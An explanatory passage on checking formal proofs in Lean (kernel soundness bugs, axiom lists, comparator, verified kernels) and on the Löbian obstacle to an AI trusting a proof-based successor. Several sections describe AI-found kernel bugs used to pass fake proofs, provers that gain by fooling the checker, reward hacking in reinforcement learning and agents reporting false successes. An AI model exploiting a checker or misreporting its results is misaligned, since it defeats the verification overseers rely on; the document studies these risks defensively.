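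The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), showed why a proof's list of axioms matters. To save time, Lean lets a proof accept the result of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. With help from GPT-5.6, the company found a string operation whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. It used this mismatch to derive a contradiction, and from that a few lines that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor marked the theorem as proved, but the list of axioms contained an entry for the compiled calculation. Lean's developers fixed the operation within five days of the report.

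A theorem's list of axioms can also change for harmless reasons. When Artificial Wasteland moved its files to a newer release of Lean, eight theorems began to depend on the axiom of choice because Lean now found a different proof of some background fact. The theorems meant the same as before, so an automatic check that compared the lists would have raised eight false alarms.

### Bugs in the kernel

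A kernel has a soundness bug if it can accept a proof of a false statement. If it accepts a proof of a contradiction, it can be made to accept a proof of any statement, including one that a dangerous successor is safe. People rarely found such bugs until AI systems became good at looking for them. In March 2026, Claude helped researchers find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. On 22 July, the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

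Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's proof exploited another kernel bug, in the rules for a complicated kind of data type, and he had found no real exception. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later. De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming mistake in the kernel and that Lean's logic was unaffected.

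Nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof. Nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but Kumar used a week-old version that had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

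Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found more bugs in the Lean kernel by searching it with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. nanoda would have caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs and a possible sixth. Two of these, including the one Kumar used, would have gone undetected even in a careful recheck of the exported proof by the official kernel.

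The usual response to such bugs is to check every important proof with several kernels. Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned this practice in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after Gopinathan's report. He could not think of a case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed, and he compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Selsam's bugs weaken this argument, because nanoda caught all of them.

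Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining complicated data types, and several of the recent bugs were in those rules. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few simple axioms and derive such definitions by ordinary proofs, so a mistake in the derivation cannot create a contradiction. These derivations are tedious, but developers have to do them only once. Lean's developers are moving some way in this direction. De Moura says they are renovating the kernel and a colleague is writing simpler ones.

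They have also begun to prove kernels correct. De Moura (2026) introduces one such kernel, con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a body of definitions and proofs, there is an interpretation in set theory that makes all of it true. The proof assumes that this set theory is consistent. It rules out programming mistakes of the kind that Kumar exploited, and con-leche still checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the Lean community turned to con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis after it appeared in November.

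Two weak points remain. The first is the official kernel, which has a record of bugs and was used to check the proof about con-leche. An accidental flaw there is unlikely to matter, since the proof would have had to run into it by chance. The second is the compiler and supporting code that turn con-leche into a running program, which may also contain bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Rust's compiler probably doesn't have the same bugs as Lean's, so a proof that both versions accept is very likely to be sound.

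### The build process and the hardware

Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean reads the file. Mathematicians use them to create notation and automate routine steps, but programs in a hostile file could change what a theorem statement means or tamper with Lean itself. Buzzard compiled Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in principle delete his files.

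The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to mislead, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends stronger checks for more doubtful proofs:

| Check | What it can catch | What the reader still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem | The libraries, the axioms and everything below |
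| List of axioms | Unfinished proofs and added axioms anywhere in the chain | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel | Code that slips in unchecked theorems | That no code has changed the statement's meaning or damaged the machine |
| Comparator | Code that alters the statement or attacks the checking process | The statement, the sandbox, comparator itself, the kernel and its logic |

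Comparator works much like the separate check in *OEIS Open*. It builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. A kernel then rechecks that data where the prover's code cannot interfere. Comparator then compares the theorem with a statement that a trusted person wrote beforehand. Since version 4.35.0, Lean can also recheck an exported proof with five kernels at once, in a mode its developers call paranoid.

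These checks take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard first tried to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. De Moura writes that the present approach to external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and the community is discussing libraries of more than a billion. If a successor came with a proof that long, perhaps only its builder would have the machines to check it, so outsiders could not check it independently.

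Hardware faults can also affect the check, since a flipped bit might turn a rejection into an acceptance. Running the check on different machines with different kernels guards against chance faults. The paranoid mode also includes a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. A more ordinary risk is that the program that runs is not the one the proof is about. Necula's host avoided this by deriving the formula from the code it was about to run, and a gate for AI systems would have to do the same with the successor's files.

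### When the prover has a stake in the verdict

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes deductive reasoning as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who resists until the argument compels agreement. Drawing on this account in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman regards a proof assistant as a mechanical version of the skeptic, and a poor substitute for the human one. A kernel checks only the steps of an argument. That is usually enough when the prover is a mathematician who would be embarrassed by a false theorem, but an AI system whose successor is awaiting approval may gain from a wrong verdict.

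A rare kernel bug matters more when a prover makes many attempts. Suppose one proof attempt in a million triggers such a bug. A prover who writes one honest proof will almost never trigger it, but one who makes a million varied attempts and keeps whatever passes has about a 63 percent chance of finding it. A second kernel with an independent bug of the same rarity reduces the honest prover's risk to one in a trillion, but it protects much less against a search. If both flaws can go into one proof, as they did in Kumar's, the searcher can look for them separately, which only doubles the work. Independent kernels are therefore most valuable when they leave no findable bugs, which is a reason to prefer verified ones.

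Training could unintentionally produce a prover that exploits faults in the checker. In reinforcement learning, AI companies reward models for proofs that the checker accepts, because this reward is easy to compute and hard to fake. A model that finds a fault in the checker gets the same reward as one that finds a real proof, and further training makes it exploit the fault more often. De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes the kernel as safety infrastructure for this reason: "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut."

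The evidence so far is mixed. The agents in the CryptoProver project reported false successes, which their developers blocked with extra gates. But Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether things will get worse. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers need 48 hours or more to discover that it is flawed.

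Thomas agrees with Max that models will try to cheat and that Lean still has bugs. He expects the defenders to win because comparator turns the whole proof into inert data, which experts can examine in many ways without interference from the attacker. The faulty Collatz proof was brittle under this kind of examination. When someone rewrote its trick as ordinary Lean source code, Lean reported an error before the code reached the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small trick inside an enormous proof. He also concedes that he gave little attention to false steps in the statement itself, which may be the easier target in proofs about successors.

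A prover can exploit an incomplete specification even if the proof checker has no bugs. A human programmer given the incomplete specification of larger(a, b) will still write a sensible program, because people know what "larger" means. An automatic search for any program with a proof might well settle on a + b, which meets that specification without comparing the two numbers. When an AI system builds its successor, the specification has to exclude every harmful program the search could reach, including ones no human engineer would think to write.

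Some of Lean's critics wanted to remove the features that Kumar had used to get his faulty definition to the kernel. De Moura refused because an attacker can bypass those features, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself and in its own process. Checking AI-built successors requires the same separation. The builder should have no access to the checker, the specification or the machine that does the checking, and it should not be able to use thousands of rejected attempts to learn where the checker is weak. The last condition is hard to meet because today's provers find proofs by trial and error against a checker.

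There is also less time to correct a mistake when a proof is used to approve a successor. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour, and anyone can recheck old theorems with the new kernel. A recheck may also reveal that a successor was approved on a faulty proof, but by then the successor will have been running, perhaps with access to the systems that would do the rechecking.

The checker will also change. Claude wrote con-leche, and AI systems will probably write faster kernels for future billion-line proofs. Whoever uses a new checker, whether a person or an AI system, will need a reason to believe that what it accepts is true.

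## What is the Löbian obstacle?

Suppose an AI system acts only on formal proofs and wants to hand over to a successor that does the same. It needs a reason to believe that whatever the successor proves is true, and the natural reason would be another proof. The Löbian obstacle is that no such proof exists if both systems write their proofs in the same theory T, meaning the same axioms and rules. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that T cannot prove that everything provable in T is true, unless T is inconsistent and therefore proves every statement. The obstacle would remain even if the kernel, the specifications and the rest of the trusted base were perfect.

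### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

Let T be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which cover addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Its sentences are about numbers, but a computer stores any string of symbols as a number, so every sentence and every proof has a number. A calculation can check whether one number stands for a proof of the sentence that another number stands for, and T can express that calculation. So for each sentence φ there is a sentence of arithmetic that means "some number stands for a proof of φ in T". Logicians write it as □φ.

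T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ, a claim about T that someone can back up by producing the proof. It is easy to confuse with □φ, a sentence in the language of T that formalizes this claim and that T itself may or may not prove.

Let ⊥ stand for a plainly false sentence such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so the sentence ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of 0 = 1") expresses the consistency of T. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that T cannot prove this sentence:

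if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem holds for every theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise, including the logic of Lean. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, points out that a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. The theorem matters more for what it implies about other theories. If a theory T cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove T consistent either, so nobody can justify a powerful theory by reasoning in a weaker one. This is why the proof that the kernel con-leche is consistent had to assume the consistency of a set theory.

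Löb's theorem is more general:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T also proves φ. The sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ, make up the soundness schema. A mathematician who trusts T accepts all of them, but T proves one only when it also proves φ, in which case the sentence follows trivially from φ. For example, if T cannot prove the Collatz conjecture, then T also cannot prove that the conjecture would be true if T had a proof of it.

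Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. The sentence ¬□⊥ is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, an instance of the soundness schema. If T proved it, T would also prove ⊥ by Löb's theorem and would be inconsistent.

### Why Löb's theorem is true

Schwarz introduces the proof with an old paradox. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then Santa Claus exists if S is true, and we have supposed that S is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is exactly what S claims, so S is true without any supposition, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

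Mathematics survives this argument, known as Curry's paradox, because T has no way to express "is true" for all its own sentences. It can express "is provable", though, and Löb's proof is the same argument with that change. It relies on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. A proof of φ corresponds to a particular number, and T can verify by calculation that this number stands for a proof of φ.
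- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Anyone with a proof of "if φ then χ" and a proof of φ can join them and add χ as the last line, by modus ponens. T can prove that this always works.
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. If φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. This is D1 again, now as a theorem inside T. Proving it for Peano arithmetic takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's diagonal lemma provides one for any property of sentences that T can express, using a trick much like the one that lets a program print its own text. Here the lemma gives a sentence ψ, the counterpart of the Santa Claus sentence, that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

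Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. T proves each of the following lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | The diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | One direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2 again, applied to the right-hand side of line 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
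| 8 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | Line 9 and the other direction of line 1 |
| 11 | □ψ | D1, applied to line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence φ, true or false, and show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. The assumption is needed only at line 8, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. Line 9 is the condition that ψ is equivalent to, so T proves ψ and therefore φ.

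In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Löb showed that it is. For such a sentence H, T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T also proves H.

### The agent and its successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent has a goal G and carries out an action b only if the formal theory T proves that if b is carried out, then G holds. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent must prove that doing so leads to G.

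Suppose the agent controls the signals on a railway. Every signal stays red unless the controller turns it green, and G is the statement that no trains collide today. An action is a whole day's plan for turning signals green. The agent considers handing over to a successor that is better at planning and follows the same rule, so the successor adopts a plan b only if it finds a proof in T that b implies G. If it finds no such proof, the signals stay red and no trains move.

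The agent can read the successor's code. From the code it can prove this in T:

for every plan b, if the successor carries out b, then □(b → G)

What it needs is this:

for every plan b, if the successor carries out b, then G

The missing link is a way to pass from "T proves that b implies G" to "b implies G":

for every plan b, □(b → G) → (b → G)

This link would complete the argument. If the successor carries out b, then b → G is provable, so b → G is true, and since the successor carries out b, no trains collide. But the link consists of instances of the soundness schema, one for each plan. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance for a plan only if it proves that the plan implies G. T therefore cannot prove the link for all plans if there is even one plan it cannot prove safe, and many possible railway plans end in collisions.

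Since T cannot prove its own consistency, the agent, reasoning in T, cannot rule out that T is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory would contain a proof that any plan is safe, including one that sends two trains towards each other on a single track. The successor might find that proof and carry out the plan, and the agent cannot prove in T that this will not happen.

The railway's engineers can reason past this point because they believe that T is sound and don't have to prove it in T. Gödel similarly observed, in a 1951 lecture that Schwarz quotes, that someone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent. This insight can't be derived from the axioms, and the agent's rule does not allow it to act on such an insight.

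The engineers also cannot solve the problem by adding the soundness schema for T as axioms and letting both generations use the enlarged theory. The agent would then need the soundness schema for the enlarged theory, and Löb's theorem applies to that theory as well. A theory that included its own soundness schema would prove every sentence, true or false.

The same kind of question arises for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Schmidhuber proved that its rewrites are optimal by reasoning about the machine from outside, but the machine may need to establish from its own axioms that the proofs its new software finds will lead to real improvements.

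### A program that should accept chocolate

A toy problem strips away the railway. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong who writes as cousin_it set it out in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, and James Payor used it in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Someone asks a computer program X one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

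The designer wants a program that accepts the chocolate and a wide range of successors, as long as no chain of successors leads to a program that refuses chocolate. Payor calls a program good if it accepts chocolate and so does every program that can be reached from it through a finite chain in which each program accepts the next. This has the same effect as saying that a good program accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors, but it avoids defining "good" in terms of itself.

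cousin_it lists some simple programs that are good. Each of them always accepts chocolate, so they differ only in their treatment of successors. One refuses every successor, which is safe but useless for a system that is meant to improve. Another accepts only exact copies of itself, so it would turn down a version with a single harmless change in the code. A more flexible program, which Payor calls Bot, accepts Y if and only if T proves that Y is good. To keep practical difficulties out of the problem, cousin_it gives the program an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given sentence is provable.

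If T is sound, Bot is good. It accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y only when T proves good(Y). Since T is sound, Y really is good, so every chain that continues from Y consists of programs that accept chocolate. An outsider can follow this argument in a minute. Yet Bot will not accept an exact copy of itself, because T cannot prove good(Bot). To see why, suppose that it could:

1. T proves good(Bot).
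2. T also proves that a good program accepts only good successors. So T proves that, for every program Y, if Bot accepts Y, then good(Y).
3. Bot accepts Y exactly when T proves good(Y). So T proves □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y.
4. Let Y be Grump, a program that always refuses chocolate. T can establish from Grump's code that Grump is not good, so good(Grump) is equivalent in T to the false sentence ⊥.
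5. Putting ⊥ in place of good(Grump) in step 3 shows that T proves □⊥ → ⊥. (D1 and D2 justify the replacement after the □ sign.)
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, T does not prove good(Bot), and Bot rejects its own copy. As long as T is sound, Bot's rule never accepts a bad successor, but here it rejects a good one.

Any program that accepts everything T can prove good will fail in the same way as an exact copy, even if its code is very different and it is much better at other tasks. Bot does accept the program that refuses all successors and the program that accepts only its own copies, since T can prove both good. So Bot could start an endless line of chocolate-accepting programs, but only by giving up the ability to judge new designs.

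Payor's working theory is that the trouble comes from the length of proofs. A proof that Bot is good would have a fixed length, but it would have to show that the conclusions of all the proofs Bot may ever rely on are true, however long those proofs are. Proofs up to a given length cause no such trouble. If φ has a proof of at most a million symbols, then T proves φ. If it has none, T can establish this by checking the finite list of candidates. Either way, T proves that if φ has a proof of at most a million symbols, then φ is true. Payor's post also describes a modified program that does accept itself.

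### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest patch is to let each successor use a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor. T₀ is Peano arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, in a form that covers every value of a variable, such as every program Y, at once. T₂ is T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can prove the schema of a weaker one. If T₀ is sound, so are all the theories in the sequence.

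Let Bot₅ accept chocolate, and accept a program Y if and only if T₅ proves that Y is good. Bot₄ through Bot₀ work the same way, using T₄ through T₀. The axioms of T₅ include the statement that whatever T₄ proves about the goodness of a program is true. So T₅ proves that Bot₄ accepts only good programs, and therefore that Bot₄ is good. Bot₅ accepts Bot₄, which accepts Bot₃, and the chain continues down to Bot₀. Bot₀ still accepts chocolate and can approve programs that T₀ proves good, but it cannot approve any successor that relies on proofs in T₀ as it does.

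Starting with a stronger theory makes the chain longer, but it still ends. If the first program uses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and a new one takes over every week, the chain lasts about 19,000 years. The designer might instead combine the axioms of all these theories into a single theory, T_ω, which proves the soundness of every theory in the sequence. But T_ω cannot prove its own soundness, so the next program has to use one of the numbered theories, say T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and the chain is finite from there. The designer can continue beyond T_ω with T_ω₊₁, T_ω₊₂ and still larger combinations. The labels of these theories are ordinals, numbers that mathematicians use to continue counting past the infinite. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such chain ends.

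Each successor loses some mathematical ability, even if it is faster and better informed than its predecessor. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a many-headed monster one at a time, and the monster may grow new heads lower down, more of them as the game goes on. The player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic (T₀) can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The predecessor's theory, T₁, can prove the general result because T₀ proves that it has a proof for each height, and T₁ includes the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. A successor that uses T₀ therefore cannot certify that a program simulating the game will always finish, although its predecessor could. The system would lose this ability for reasons unrelated to any task, even though each generation was supposed to improve on the last.

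### Why the agent cannot look ahead

If the railway agent knew which plan its successor would choose, it could look for its own proof that the plan is safe. Once T proves b → G for that plan, the agent no longer has to infer "true" from "provable", so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The same would be true of a successor with ten possible plans, as long as the agent could prove each of them safe.

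The agent usually can't look ahead because of the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, an agent must reason about its smarter successors in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. A railway agent that could work out its successor's plan could carry out the plan itself and would gain little from the replacement. A successor with the same ability but faster hardware might still be worth building, but even then the agent would have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance. The successor's plan also depends on delays and breakdowns that have not happened yet. If a plan depends on just 100 yes-or-no facts about the day, there are about 10^30 possible situations.

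*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a technical agenda for MIRI, uses the name Vingean reflection for the study of reliable methods for reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. People already do something like this. The wiki article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its moves against him, but they understood how it searched through possible continuations of the game, which gave them good grounds to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning.

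For agents that use proofs, the article turns the principle into a rule that the agent should refer to its successor's actions only within general statements, such as "for every plan b that the successor carries out", and never by naming a particular plan. The railway agent needed a statement of this form and could not prove it.

The obstacle does not arise merely because the agent cannot foresee its successor's actions. The proof about larger(a, b) also covers inputs that nobody has looked at, and Löb's theorem does not interfere with it because the code contains the reason the answer is right. The railway successor's code, by contrast, contains an instruction to act on any plan for which a proof turns up. The reason a plan is safe will be in that proof, which does not exist yet when the agent has to decide. The agent gets stuck because all it knows about the plan is that T will prove it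 safe. If the successor instead followed a fixed rule, such as never turning a signal green unless the next two stretches of track are empty, the agent might well prove in T that every plan the successor could adopt is safe.

Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs because proofs seemed to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. MIRI did not expect real agents to work this way. The usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, does not respect the Vingean principle because it treats the agent as having already worked out what every option leads to. Research on tiling has since moved beyond proofs, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility.

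## What ways round the obstacle are known?

By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove in general that whatever T proves is true, so every way round the obstacle replaces that proof with something else. Researchers have tried giving a guarantee with an unspecified limit, requiring a fresh proof at each handover, capping the length of proofs, using probabilities, and relying on trust that lies outside the logic. Each approach lets an agent accept at least some successors that reason as it does, but some narrow the range of acceptable successors and others rest on assumptions that the agent cannot check.

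### Trust up to an unspecified number

Each program's theory has a definite number, such as the 5 in T₅, and each successor has to use a lower one, so the chain of ever weaker theories ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents also describes a remedy, parametric polymorphism, that leaves the number open. Yudkowsky (2013) announced the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* as an early draft that the two had refined at two workshops, one of them with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano.

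The remedy starts from Peano arithmetic and adds a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for a natural number that no axiom specifies. The resulting theory, T_κ, also has a new axiom for each sentence φ, in a form that covers every value of a variable:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ

An outsider who trusts Peano arithmetic can see that these axioms are safe to add. If κ is 0, the axioms hold trivially, so every theorem of T_κ is true. If κ is 1, they mean only that the theorems of T_κ are true for κ = 0, which follows from the previous step. So every theorem is also true for κ = 1, and by the same reasoning for κ = 2 and all larger numbers.

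Löb's theorem causes no problem here. For a sentence φ that does not mention κ, the new axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ". T_κ cannot remove the condition, because that would require proving κ > 0, and all its theorems are true for κ = 0.

To apply this to the chocolate problem, the designer has to put κ into the definition of safety. Let good(Y, n) mean that in every chain of accepted successors starting with Y, the first n programs accept chocolate. Bot_κ accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y if and only if T_κ proves good(Y, κ). T_κ can prove good(Bot_κ, κ) in four steps:

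1. If κ = 0, good(Bot_κ, κ) makes no demand on any program, so it holds.
2. If κ > 0 and Bot_κ accepts Y, then T_κ proves good(Y, κ).
3. By the new axiom for this sentence, good(Y, κ − 1) holds, so the first κ − 1 programs in any chain from Y accept chocolate.
4. Bot_κ accepts chocolate too, so any chain from Bot_κ starts with κ programs that accept it.

Bot_κ therefore accepts an exact copy of itself, the copy accepts another copy, and every generation keeps the full strength of T_κ. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* (2014) explains that the chain does not end when κ runs out, because an agent of this kind never discovers anything about κ, so no generation can find out that the number is too small. Since the theorems of T_κ hold for every value of κ, the outsider knows that no program in the chain refuses chocolate.

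The agent itself can prove less than the outsider. T_κ proves that if κ = 5, the first five programs will accept chocolate, but it cannot remove the condition. The goal also has to refer to κ. The railway agent's goal G, that no trains collide today, does not mention κ, so from a proof of b → G the agent can conclude only "if κ > 0, then b → G". The designer could change the goal to "no trains collide in the next κ minutes". This works for avoiding harm, because the goal is trivially met when κ = 0. A task with a deadline, such as delivering a cargo by noon, has no natural equivalent.

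### A new proof for each successor

Payor keeps the ordinary theory T and changes what the program has to prove. For Bot to accept its own copy, T would have had to prove that all of Bot's future proofs would be right. In *Working through a small tiling result*, the new program only needs a proof that each later successor will come with a proof of its own. The new definition, written here as good′, is:

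good′(X) means that X accepts chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □good′(Y)

The definition refers to itself, but only inside the □, as a piece of text that T may or may not prove. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence with this property. The new program, Bot′, accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if and only if T proves good′(Y). To see whether Bot′ accepts itself, put Bot′ into the definition in place of X. It does accept chocolate, and the part about successors becomes:

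for every Y, if □good′(Y), then □good′(Y)

This has the form "if P, then P", so T proves it without assuming its own soundness. T therefore proves good′(Bot′), and Bot′ accepts a copy of itself.

This fits Payor's theory that the length of proofs caused the trouble. Bot′ only needs a proof that whenever a successor appears, a proof about that successor, however long, will exist at that time.

Bot′ is also more flexible than a program that accepts only exact copies. Payor uses Löb's theorem to show that Bot′ accepts the original Bot and every program that Bot accepted. By the same theorem, all definitions that fit the description of good′ are provably equivalent, so one reader withdrew an objection that programs based on different definitions might reject one another.

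Payor also gives an example of a successor that Bot′ wrongly refuses. This program, which can be called Twice, accepts Y if and only if T proves that T proves good′(Y). If T is sound, Twice accepts exactly the programs that Bot′ accepts, so it is just as safe. But to accept Twice, Bot′ needs T to prove:

for every Y, □□good′(Y) → □good′(Y)

Let Y be Grump, the program that always refuses chocolate. Then good′(Grump) is equivalent to the false sentence ⊥, and the line becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. This is an instance of the soundness schema □φ → φ, with □⊥ as φ. If T proved it, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove □⊥, which states that T is inconsistent. A sound theory does not prove this, so Bot′ rejects Twice.

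Parametric polymorphism handles this example better. If T_κ proves that T_κ proves good(Y, κ), the new axioms apply twice. The first application yields "T_κ proves good(Y, κ)" unchanged, because κ occurs there only inside a quoted sentence. The second yields good(Y, κ − 1). So Bot_κ accepts a version of Twice that uses T_κ.

A more basic limitation of Payor's remedy is that good′ is weaker than safety. If Bot′ satisfies good′, every successor it accepts has a proof, but the chain is safe only if the conclusions of those proofs are true. If T were inconsistent, it would prove good′(Grump) and Bot′ would accept Grump, yet Bot′ would still satisfy good′. An outsider who believes that T is sound can follow the chain and see that each program accepts chocolate, but the agent cannot do this in T, so the designer has to assume soundness in the agent's place.

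Payor calls the remedy brittle and notes that someone proposed the idea at least 13 years earlier. The remedy works because the extra □ in the definition matches the successor's own search for proofs, so it may not work for a successor organised differently.

### Limits on the length of proofs

Capping the length of the successor's proofs avoids the obstacle in principle, because T can check each of the finitely many candidates. But the list is too long to check in practice, since 50 symbols give about 10^170 strings of length 100.

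Much shorter arguments exist. In 1986 the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that, for theories T such as Peano arithmetic, the shortest proof in T that T has no contradiction with a proof of n symbols or fewer grows no faster than a fixed power of n. T cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. This is enough because no sentence in a proof of n symbols can be longer than n symbols. T can then prove that the axioms in a proof of that length are true and that each inference rule leads from true sentences to true ones.

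Pudlák also showed that the shortest proof grows at least as fast as some positive power of n, using a finite version of Gödel's argument built on a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof of n symbols or fewer". So for any particular limit, T can prove that a successor with that limit is good, but the proof gets longer as the limit rises. One such successor accepts Y if and only if good(Y) has a proof of at most n symbols. T proves that this program is good, but the program accepts a copy of itself only if that proof has at most n symbols. Pudlák's bounds do not settle whether it does.

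A single proof for all limits at once would avoid the growing cost. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a theorem that rules this out. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Roughly, Critch's theorem is:

if T ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a number K such that T ⊢ for all k > K, p(k)

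Here f is a computable function that grows faster than a certain lower bound. If p(k) is the false sentence ⊥ for every k, the conclusion is that T is inconsistent. So a consistent theory cannot prove, for all k at once, that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(k) symbols.

Critch's argument follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but tracks proof lengths. For example, the rule for joining two proofs becomes □ₐ(p → q) → (□_b p → □_{a+b+c} q), where c is a fixed number of symbols for the joining step. He counts symbols instead of lines because a single line can be arbitrarily long. He also writes numbers in binary, so writing a limit k takes only about log k symbols.

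Critch applied the bounded version of Löb's theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a case in which the theorem is helpful. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, though Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got this wrong at first. T can prove that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

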